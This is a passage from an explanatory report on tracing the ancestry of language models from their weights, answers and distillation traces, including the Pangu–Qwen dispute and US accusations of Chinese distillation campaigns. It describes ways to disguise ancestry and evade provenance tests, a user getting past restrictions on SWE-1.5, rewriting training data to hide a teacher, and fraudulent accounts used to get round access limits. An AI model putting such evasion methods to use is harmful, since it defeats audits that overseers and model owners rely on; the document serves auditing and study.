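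The method also gave 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from Llama-3.1-8B, and 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ for a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from Qwen1.5-1.8B. It found no relation between DeepSeek-V3-Base and Kimi K2, two Chinese models of similar design. (The pruned Llama is the other pair that Spanner missed. Meta had followed the pruning with long distillation. A negative result from one test is therefore weak evidence of independence.)

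These exponents shouldn't be taken literally. Zhang proves that the rotation is random when one table consists of fresh random numbers, but extending this to trained tables is an assumption. The chance that a file was mislabelled is also far greater than one in 10⁴⁷⁵⁰. The test is supported by its correct results on controls. Zhang trained four small models from two random starts on two datasets, and found a relation only between models with the same start.

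That control also shows that the test detects a common random start, which two developers could have without copying if they ran the same code with the same random seed. Long training may remove the resemblance, at least for some tests. Ritch compared two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that began with identical weights. The distance between them was 1.46 after 4,000 steps and 1.55 at the end.

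Distillation leaves no such trace. For the four student–teacher pairs that Ritch could measure, the median distance was 1.568, the same as for unrelated models. A white-box test should therefore identify R1-Distill-Llama-70B as a Llama model and give no sign of R1.

### Models with two parents

A merge appears related to both parents. Across 32 comparisons, the median distance between a merge and a parent was 0.146, about the same as for a fine-tune. Even DARE, a merging technique that randomly discards most of each fine-tune's changes and enlarges the rest, left the merge only 0.77–0.81 from each parent.

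When the parents are known and the merge is a plain average, the proportions follow from arithmetic. The averaging formula rearranges to

θ − θ₂ = α(θ₁ − θ₂)

which is one equation for every weight, all with the same unknown share α. A merged weight of 0.505 from parents at 0.54 and 0.47 gives α = 0.035/0.07 = 0.5. If billions of other weights give the same answer, the case is closed. If they disagree, the developer may have used different shares in different layers, trained the merge further, or included a parent that the tester doesn't know about.

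Ritch's distances fit this simple picture. Qwen3-1.7B and its base are about 0.287 apart, and an equal merge of the two is 0.143–0.146 from each. Adding 1.5 times the post-training changes to the base produced a model 0.430 from the base and 0.148 from Qwen3-1.7B, or about 1.5 and 0.5 times the original gap. But this is an easy case, with only two closely related parents. Distances alone can't distinguish a merge from an intermediate stage of training, which may lie between the same two models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* still lists merging among the problems that need study.

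The parents of an averaged model usually share a base model, and testing against that base shows where the weights originated. Each parent's share in the average therefore often doesn't matter for determining national origin.

A model assembled from whole layers can have parts from unrelated developers, and a tester can compare it with other models piece by piece. Zhu and colleagues did this with the hybrid model StripedHyena-Nous-7B and found that its embedding table and some of its attention matrices probably came from Mistral-7B, while other parts did not. Zhang found that SOLAR's 48 layers are the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24.

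### Reconstructing family trees

With enough pairwise distances, researchers can try to reconstruct a whole family tree of models. Horwitz and colleagues proposed this task, which they called Model Tree. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) summarises their two-step method, MoTHer. MoTHer first links the models whose weights differ least, then gives each link a direction using kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Kurtosis tends to move steadily in one direction during training, so it can indicate which of two linked models came later. The method needs models of the same width and depth.

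Spanner drops that restriction, but it doesn't show the direction of descent. Ritch tested it on 117 models from 34 documented lineages. In 40 of 49 tests on models with descendants, the better of two standard tree-building procedures grouped the model with all its documented descendants and no other models. The order within a family was harder to recover. When one of three related models should have been between the other two, the distances placed it there in 75–84% of cases, depending on the type of relationship.

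Merges pose a more basic problem, since a model with two parents doesn't fit on a tree at all.

Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two models that appeared unrelated to their listed parents, one labeled as a Gemma derivative and the other as a Llama derivative. Several others were closer to a different member of the listed family. For example, eight fine-tunes that named Qwen3-1.7B as their parent almost exactly matched its base model. Errors of that kind don't affect national origin. The sample was small and not random, and Ritch stops short of calling the labels wrong, so 2% is at best a rough first estimate of how often a stated parent is false.

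A much larger audit would be affordable. Ritch estimates that Spanner could compare 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another in about 17 hours, for about $30 of rented computing, not counting downloads. AWM would need 86 days and about $3,700.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

The best-known accusation based on weights involves two Chinese companies. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's evidence.

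For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gives four curves for each model that show how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves for each matrix. The correlations for Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

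Yoon and colleagues also checked the method on known derivatives. NVIDIA's fine-tune of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same curves as the original, and a documented upcycled Qwen model stayed close to its parent. Pangu has a different tokenizer from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues guessed that this was because Huawei had replaced some of the embeddings.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied the accusation on July 5. It said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model, The Decoder reported. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

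Huawei's published code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The notice indicates that Huawei reused Qwen code, but it could still have trained its own weights from scratch.

The statistic itself has a more serious weakness. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the four curves reduce about 14 billion weights to 192 numbers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, so fewer than 192 of these observations are independent. Two smooth curves with a similar overall shape can correlate strongly by chance, or because the developers used similar designs and training settings.

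In Yoon and colleagues' own comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, although most pairs came from different families. Within the Qwen family the range was 0.4 to 0.9, and not all of those models are known to descend from one another. A correlation of 0.927 is unusual by comparison, but twelve models, several of them related, are too few to show how often unrelated models of similar depth and training would reach it.

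Independent evidence suggests that similarity between attention layers can be mistaken for shared ancestry. In Zhang's experiment with four small models, those that started from different random weights still developed similar patterns in their attention layers, although their embeddings showed no relation. Zhang also found CKA scores above 0.9 between some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, which have no known common ancestor.

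A similarity score therefore needs a baseline of scores on the same measure from models known to be unrelated, preferably models of similar size, design and training data. (An accusation against Solar Open, a South Korean model, later faced the same difficulty.) The baseline must also suit the number of models searched. Hugging Face had about 442,000 text-generation models in November 2026, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could return over 4,000 false relatives for a single model.

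The public evidence has not settled the dispute. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and Zhang's later comparison of 25 models still listed Pangu Pro MoE as of unclear origin. The correlation was a good reason to run a stronger test, but it did not prove copying. The answer would make no difference to a rule about national origin, since both companies are Chinese.

### How far disguise works

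Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can easily defeat the weaker tests. Reordering the weights defeats direct comparison, and Zhu and colleagues found other changes that evade HuRef without altering the model's output. Their own robust test still worked after these changes. It also identified a Llama 2 derivative after they replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a new one trained from scratch.

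Cruder changes tend to ruin a model before they hide its ancestry. Zhang added random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B-Base until its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but the test statistic remained at 99.8% of its maximum. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint still identified Llama 2-7B after pruning had made the model worse at predicting text than a much older type of network.

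These results cover only the disguises that researchers thought of, and Ritch did not test Spanner against an adversary. A developer with enough computing power can also keep training until little of the original remains, though this becomes nearly as expensive as building a new model. It seems reasonable to trust a strong positive result from a well-calibrated test, and to treat a negative one with more caution when the developer had a motive to hide something.

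A company can avoid all these tests by keeping its weights private, as Anysphere did with Composer 2. An outsider can then examine only the model's answers.

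## Can ancestry be proved from a model's answers alone?

A model's answers can give good evidence of its ancestry, but rarely the near-certainty that its weights can. Tests that use only the answers, known as black-box tests, are all that an outsider can run on most commercial products. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes such a test, explains that they are less reliable than tests on weights because answers are partly random. The same question can get a different answer a minute later, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

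### Informal clues

Asking a model for its name is a poor test of its ancestry. A model learns what to call itself from its training text, which may include answers that other models wrote, as V3-Base's did. A developer can also train a new name into a derivative, or supply one in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a product adds to each conversation.

Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* (2025) reports that after a developer got around the restrictions on Cognition's SWE-1.5, the model's output described it as built on GLM. This fits the other evidence about SWE-1.5 but would prove little on its own, because a model trained on some of GLM's answers might produce the same output.

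Sudden switches into Chinese are similarly weak evidence. Cursor's first Composer model, for example, produced code containing Chinese text. A partner at the investment firm Alley Corp wrote that Composer had also switched its running commentary to Chinese and would not go back to English.

Another developer noted that Composer used the same tokenizer as DeepSeek's models. Outsiders can check such a claim if the interface reports how many tokens each request used. They send a few hundred unusual strings, count the tokens with each candidate's published tokenizer, and look for one that matches the reported count every time. The result is objective, but a developer can train a model from scratch with a copied tokenizer or replace the tokenizer in a derived model.

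Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that almost never occurred in the training text, so the model has not learned how to handle them and may produce an unrelated word when asked to repeat one. A derivative may keep its parent's odd responses. Because these responses depend on the weights as well as the tokenizer, they are a somewhat better clue to ancestry than the tokenizer alone. But a few matches are only a lead unless the tester knows how often unrelated models with the same tokenizer respond alike.

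### Counting matching first tokens

Nikolić and colleagues replaced such clues with a statistical test. For prompts, they had five commercial models write incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Many words could come next, so unrelated models will often choose different ones. "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model continues it with "be".

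The tester sends T such prompts, chosen at random, to the model under suspicion and to its suspected parent, and keeps only the first token of each reply. (If a model picks its tokens at random, the tester repeats the prompt and takes the most frequent one.) The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens are the same:

μ = (number of prompts with matching first tokens) / T

A value of μ means little by itself. OpenAI trained GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium separately, yet they gave the same first token on 64% of prompts. The tester therefore also compares the suspect with control models, which should resemble the suspected parent in purpose and ability but cannot be the suspect's ancestors. The tester then uses a z-test, a standard test for comparing two percentages, to check whether the suspected parent matches the suspect more often than each control does.

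Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most about 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test reports descent only if the suspected parent beats every control.

Here is an invented example. Out of 1,000 prompts, the suspect matches its suspected parent on 62% and the closest control on 48%. The average of the two is 55%, so if the samples are treated as independent:

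z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur about once in six billion trials. The other controls match less often, so their p-values are even smaller, and the test result is positive for descent.

The samples aren't independent, because both percentages come from the same 1,000 prompts. A paired test would count only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models matches the suspect. If both match on 420 prompts, the suspected parent alone matches on 200 and the control alone on 60, so z = 140/√260, or about 8.7. The simpler formula is conservative in this case.

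Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. One of their two benchmarks used ten well-known originals, including two Qwen models and a DeepSeek coding model, with ten fine-tunes of each. The task was to pick the parent from a list. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found the parent of 80–90% of the derivatives (its recall).

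On the benchmark of models under a billion parameters, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a slight difference in μ becomes statistically significant, whatever its cause. Choosing prompts more carefully helped more than adding them. By favouring prompts on which the known models disagreed, Nikolić and colleagues got about the same accuracy from 500 prompts as from 3,000 random ones.

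The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. A control that is itself a derivative raises the baseline and can make the test miss a real parent. A likely example is Sailor-0.5B, which the benchmark of small models lists as an original. Its developers in Singapore made it by further training Qwen1.5-0.5B, and the two models gave the same first token on 61% of prompts.

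A low p-value in this test is evidence that two models are similar, but similarity can have causes other than descent. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed this with two small research models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped, which were trained separately on nearly the same text, the second with duplicates removed. The two models gave the same first token on 79.8% of prompts, while a real fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B matched it on only 77.1%. With the original ten controls, the test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

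Commercial developers rarely train on such similar data. But many draw on the same public web pages, so the controls should include models trained as similarly as possible to the suspected parent.

### Chat interfaces and shared mistakes

Products add a further difficulty by wrapping each request in a chat template, the markers and formatting that separate the user's words from the model's. A model that receives an unfinished sentence this way may ask what the user wants instead of finishing it. Its first token then reflects its conversational training more than its ancestry.

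In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured how much this matters. They queried 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each in the way its documentation recommends, and compared five methods on 770 pairs, 98 of them related. Some unrelated pairs were deliberately difficult, such as Qwen models of similar design but separate origin.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
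|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | Answers to 40 multiple-choice questions | 0.967 | 87.8% |
| LLMmap | Learned summaries of answers to selected queries | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| ZeroPrint (*Reading Between the Lines*) | How answers change when the prompt changes | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | First tokens | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| LLMPrint | Preferences between pairs of tokens | 0.516 | 7.1% |

First-token matching did little better than guessing. But when Zhang and colleagues sent raw prompts to every model, without chat templates, it scored 0.988 and Stemma scored 0.965. First-token matching therefore works on interfaces that complete raw text, which chat products seldom do.

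Stemma relies on shared wrong answers, which are more distinctive than right ones because any two capable models will give many of the same right answers. From 3,000 exam questions, the tester selects 40 that the suspected parent consistently gets wrong. For each question, the parent must choose the same wrong option when the options are reordered, prefer it by a clear margin, and answer differently from an unrelated model. The tester then asks the suspected descendant the same 40 questions, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often it gives the parent's wrong answer.

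In one illustration, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its source, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the post-trained version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21.

Stemma also worked when Zhang and colleagues changed the system prompt, assigned the model a role, asked for step-by-step reasoning, added retrieved documents, or altered how randomly the model picked its tokens. Across 1,260 pairs, including these variants, it identified 93.5% of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its developers also designed the benchmark, so an outside comparison would be welcome.

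*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model that hasn't learned the year can still guess from about 500 plausible ones, so two unrelated models will seldom give the same wrong answer, although guesses cluster around likely dates. According to Li, the rate of shared wrong answers distinguishes models that share weights and successive post-trained versions from models that a developer trained from scratch.

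### Comparing whole answers

*LLM DNA* compares models by the meaning of their complete answers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sent 600 prompts to each of 305 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used a separate model to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" get similar numbers. They joined each model's 600 lists and compressed them with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between models. They then trained a classifier on known examples to identify which models are related.

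It classified 92–93% of the test pairs correctly, and leaving out the chat templates added only one to three percentage points. Prompts made of random words worked about as well as real questions.

These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than the one Zhang and colleagues set. Wu and colleagues used 83 related pairs and 83 unrelated pairs drawn at random, so the models in most of the unrelated pairs probably came from clearly different families. Each test run used only about 33 pairs.

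The method can also suggest a parent when the documentation is vague. The model card for Microsoft's Orca-2-13B describes the model as a fine-tune of Llama without giving the version. Based on the model's answers, the method grouped it with the chat versions of Llama.

### Probabilities and training records

Some tests need more than a model's text output. One, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses the order of a model's training data. Models retain recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a derivative should assign somewhat higher probabilities to passages from late in its parent's training run. The tester measures the rank correlation between those probabilities and the passages' order in training.

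Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and an independent model should correlate with it only by chance, even if it learned from the same text. This test therefore gives an exact p-value, which the other methods lack. The two Pythia models that gave misleading results on the first-token test showed no significant relation on this one.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear over enough passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The signal also survived long further training. When a Pythia model had trained for 70,000 steps and then for another 70,000, the order of the earlier data still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. The test also exposed a labelling error in the published Pythia-2.8B-deduped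 model, which matched the training order of the data with duplicates left in.

The tester needs the parent model's training data in the order it was used. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models' weights but not this data. Either company could run the test itself, but an outside authority would need its cooperation. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

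The test works best when the interface reveals the probability of each token. A 2025 estimate put the test's cost at about $179 at the prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. When an interface returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from sampled answers. Three million prompts with one sampled answer each gave a p-value of 0.00016 on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo.

Complete lists of next-token probabilities would reveal another signature. A model's last step multiplies its internal numbers by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Qwen2.5-0.5B computes about 150,000 scores from 896 internal numbers, so the scores can vary in only 896 independent ways. The matrix determines those ways, and separately trained models have different matrices. A tester with somewhat more than 896 complete lists could therefore work out how the scores can vary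 and compare the result with a candidate parent's published weights. The match would be exact if the derivative kept the parent's matrix and approximate if fine-tuning changed it.

Few interfaces return anything close to a complete list of token probabilities. Some give them for a handful of the most likely tokens, and many give none. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which introduced LLMPrint, says that tests for interfaces that expose token probabilities are largely unexplored.

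### Tests on models of product size

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in major products, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

| Test | What the product must return | What else the tester needs | Size of models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | First token, ideally without a chat template | Candidate parents and controls | 30 million to 4 billion |
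| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities, or very many answers | The parent's training data in order | 1 to 12 billion |
| Stemma | Text | The parent's token probabilities | 1.7 to 14 billion |
| Wu and colleagues | Text | Known related and unrelated pairs | 100 million to 70 billion |
| Li | Text | Answers from candidate parents | 135 million to 1.6 trillion, and closed models |

Stemma needs token probabilities only from the suspected parent. If the parent is an open-weight model, anyone can run it and read those probabilities. Li's study, which covers 201 models from 27 suppliers, is the only one of the five that clearly includes models as large as the leading products. But the ancestry of closed models is rarely public, so it is hard to check what the method infers about them.

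*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did test commercial services, but to check whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. The method collects questions about obscure numerical facts that the genuine model answers consistently, right or wrong, and measures how often the reseller's model gives different answers. Across 16 commercial models, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself.

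Shared errors can therefore identify large commercial models cheaply, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. However, a fine-tune of the advertised model may also give different answers, so a mismatch doesn't rule out descent. Fang and colleagues also audited 28 services on six reselling platforms and found that seven were inconsistent with the model they advertised. A company that buys access through a reseller may not know which model it is using.

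### Where the tests fail

A product that divides requests among several models, as DoorDash's code reviewer does, weakens any test that assumes a single model answers every prompt. In the invented case above, suppose that only a tenth of the prompts reached the derivative and the rest went to a model that matches both the suspected parent and the control on 48% of prompts. The overall match rate with the suspected parent would fall from 62% to 49.4%, and z would fall from 6.3 to about 0.6.

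More queries can partly make up for this. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected substitution 95% of the time when as little as 15% of the traffic went to another model. That result assumes random routing. If the product routes requests by difficulty, short test sentences may never reach the model that handles harder ones.

A test can identify a model's parent only if the parent is on the list of candidates. Otherwise, it may find no match, or it may pick a close relative, such as another fine-tune of the same base. Mistaking one Qwen model for another would still give the right country of origin. But a search that included only American models could not reveal a Chinese parent, and no list would include an unreleased base.

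Heavy post-training makes the parent harder to recognise. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the distance between its answers and the original's was 0.69 after ten examples and 0.80 after 10,000, so the change levelled off, at least at that scale. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test missed some fine-tunes, three of which had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. None of these experiments resembles Cursor's long further training of Composer 2, and it is unclear how well a black-box test would have worked there.

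The published success rates also apply only when nobody is trying to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both leave deliberate evasion out of their evaluations. A company that controls the interface can change the model's answers, and it can anticipate public questions more easily than new, private ones. Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions for this reason, but they don't claim the test is secure against a supplier that recognises every question.

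Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. Their advice seems right for all these methods when a company disputes the result. A strong match on several methods would be a good reason to demand the company's records or weights.

Even a true match in answers doesn't prove that two models share weights, because distillation can also produce one. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related in their benchmark.

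## Can a distilled model be traced to its teacher?

Researchers can often pick a distilled model's teacher out of a short list of candidates. Proving that a model had an unknown teacher, or that its developer copied one deliberately, is much harder. Tests on weights can identify the student's base model but not its teacher, because the student receives only the teacher's text. To detect distillation, researchers therefore have to look for habits the student learned from that text and rule out other sources.

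### Habits of wording

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, looked for teachers' habits in students made from GPT-2. They trained each student on the outputs of one of five larger models: two from the Llama 3 family, two from Mistral and one from Google's Gemma 2 family. The tasks included summarising articles, answering questions and following instructions. Comparing a student's text with each teacher's identified the right teacher little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of about 0.52. Picking the teacher that gave the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable. On one dataset, Gemma assigned especially low probabilities to its own student's summaries.

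Grammar was a better clue. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old museum opened" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' texts and trained a classifier to tell the five teachers apart by them. On the students' texts, the classifier identified the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Using counts of short word sequences instead gave 44–68%. So a teacher's sentence patterns carry over to the student, but even on the best dataset the classifier was wrong nearly three times in ten. It also had to choose one of the five, so it could not have shown that a student's teacher was none of them.

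### Comparing a student with an earlier version

Some of a student model's behavior may predate the distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the student with an earlier version of the same model, called the reference. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the reference is the Llama model that DeepSeek started from.

The tester collects answers from each candidate teacher and measures how well the student and the reference predict them:

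score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

Here ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average surprise per token for the reference and the student. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the token the teacher generated. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

In an invented example, surprise on teacher A's answers falls from 1.00 in the reference to 0.70 in the student, and surprise on teacher B's answers falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The student predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes simple text. But training reduced surprise much more on A's answers (by 0.30, against 0.05 on B's), so A is more likely to be the teacher.

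Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 small students from three teachers, and the test identified the correct teacher from four candidates every time. Without the reference, the same probabilities gave the wrong teacher for all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b. In a further experiment, the right teacher ranked first after a student had trained on only 32 examples.

The test also worked on seven public models whose training Rawat and colleagues did not control. Six were the R1 distills, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which was also trained on R1's outputs. For all seven, R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers, which included Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3.

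This success depended on having R1's written reasoning, which DeepSeek makes public. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the test failed to identify the teacher of any of the seven students. This seriously limits the test's use in accusations about American models, because many closed models show only a summary of their reasoning or none at all. Unusual instructions can also hide the teacher's identity. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama write its answers in a specialised format, the test was right for only two of four students. Adding examples of the student's own answers to the prompts raised this to three.

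The real teacher may also be missing from the list, so the test reports distillation only if the best candidate beats the second by more than a set margin. Rawat and colleagues chose a margin that gave the right result in 85.5% of cases with their own students, where half the cases had the true teacher removed from the list. The same margin was right in only 15 of 28 cases with the public models. They also tested each of the seven public R1 students in turn, using a margin set on the other six. This detected six of the seven and made no false accusations when R1 was removed from the list.

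The margin therefore needs calibrating on known students of the suspected teacher. Without such students, the test produced five false positives in 19 controlled cases where the true teacher had been removed.

An investigator could train models specifically to serve as those known cases. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some of these "shadow models" on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. The tester then checks which group the suspect resembles and calculates a p-value. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and students made from Llama-3.2-3B, the test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. The study is preliminary and used a single teacher, and training shadow models for a suspect with a trillion parameters would be expensive.

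### Marks planted in advance

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by marking its model's outputs. In a common scheme, the provider uses a secret key and the last two tokens of the text to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the division changes at each step. The provider makes the model slightly favour green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text will tend to favour the same tokens.

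To test a suspect, the provider gives it n different passages and measures g, the share of next tokens that are green. A model that never trained on marked text should average 0.5. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious p-value for any g above that:

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 passages and 52% green tokens, p is about 0.0003. If only a quarter of the student's training data carried the mark and the excess over 50% shrank in proportion, the share of green tokens would be 50.5% and p would be about 0.61, which is no evidence. The provider would then need 160,000 passages to bring p back to 0.0003.

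Marking also makes the teacher's answers worse, because the best next token is sometimes red. Xu and colleagues limit this loss in quality by using a small stand-in for the student to estimate which green tokens a student would learn most readily, then favouring mainly those. They marked the outputs of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama students on them. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics problems, their method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older method. The advantage disappeared when only a very small share of the training data was marked.

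Checking for a planted mark is more practical than the other tests in some ways, because the provider can use ordinary text answers and needs no earlier version of the suspect or list of rival teachers. But only someone with the key can run the test, so a court or regulator would need the provider's cooperation. The test also can't detect distillation from answers that the provider never marked. According to earlier research cited by Rawat and colleagues, further training can often weaken or remove such marks.

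### Resemblance without deliberate copying

These tests can show that a model learned from text like the teacher's, but not that its developer set out to collect that text. The web contains many answers written by ChatGPT and Claude, and a developer who trains on recent web pages will take in some of them. DeepSeek said this had happened with V3-Base. This is the main reason a model that resembles ChatGPT, or even calls itself ChatGPT, may not be the product of a distillation campaign.

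Rawat and colleagues found possible traces of OpenAI's o1 in Google's Gemma 3 models. Both o1 and o3 use unusual typographic characters more often than other models do. To test for this habit, the researchers compared a model's scores for o1's answers as written and with those characters replaced by plain codes. Four students they had trained on o1's answers showed gaps of 0.057–0.073 between the two scores. They expected no gap in Gemma 3, since they had no reason to think that Google had distilled o1, but three Gemma 3 models showed small, statistically significant gaps of 0.007–0.037. The two Gemma 2 models, which Google released before o1 existed, showed no significant gap. Text from o1 on the web would explain this pattern, though other changes in Google's training data might too.

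Incidental exposure also complicates their result for DeepSeek-R1. As the reference they used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model. Two candidates, o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, ranked near the top, and the character gap was 0.937. That is about 13 times the largest gap among the students that really did learn from o1, so it probably reflects more than distillation. DeepSeek trained the two models separately, and the comparison covers everything that changed between them, including newer web pages. Rawat and colleagues call the finding preliminary. (One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)

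Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the test ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers. It seems more likely that all of them share traits with o1, whose own score is lower because OpenAI hides its full reasoning. The test also used a poor reference model, because OpenAI has published no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss. Rawat and colleagues instead used GPT-2 XL, a much older model with a different architecture.

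The evidence for QwQ-32B is stronger, because Alibaba had published a preview version only four months earlier. R1 came out between the two releases and ranked clearly first among the possible teachers of the later one. If Alibaba did train on R1's outputs, both teacher and student are Chinese.

A developer can also deliberately reduce a student's resemblance to its teacher. *TraceForge* (2026) presents a method in which a model from the student's family writes the reasoning used for training. In one variant, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also writes the final answers, so the student trains on no text from Claude or OpenAI's models. *TraceForge* describes the resulting data as "on every count, the family's own". Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their test would identify the original teacher, the model that rewrote its text, or neither.

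### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

To trace distillation, American companies have relied mainly on records of requests to their models. Lawfare reported that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to make the R1 distills. It would be plenty for post-training, even if several labs divided it.

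The US government took up the accusation in April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about it (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave much more detail in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through proxy services known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

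The advisory also lists the American models each company used. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies say Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's programming and customer-service skills.

These are specific claims from agencies with access to intelligence, but the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot don't include the underlying records, and some details conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for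 anyone to download and run.

Request records also can't show what a company did with the answers. A buyer might use them to compare models, write software or train a competitor. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development, but billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the 14.8 trillion used in V3-Base's pre-training. Their claim could still be true of particular skills the companies added in post-training.

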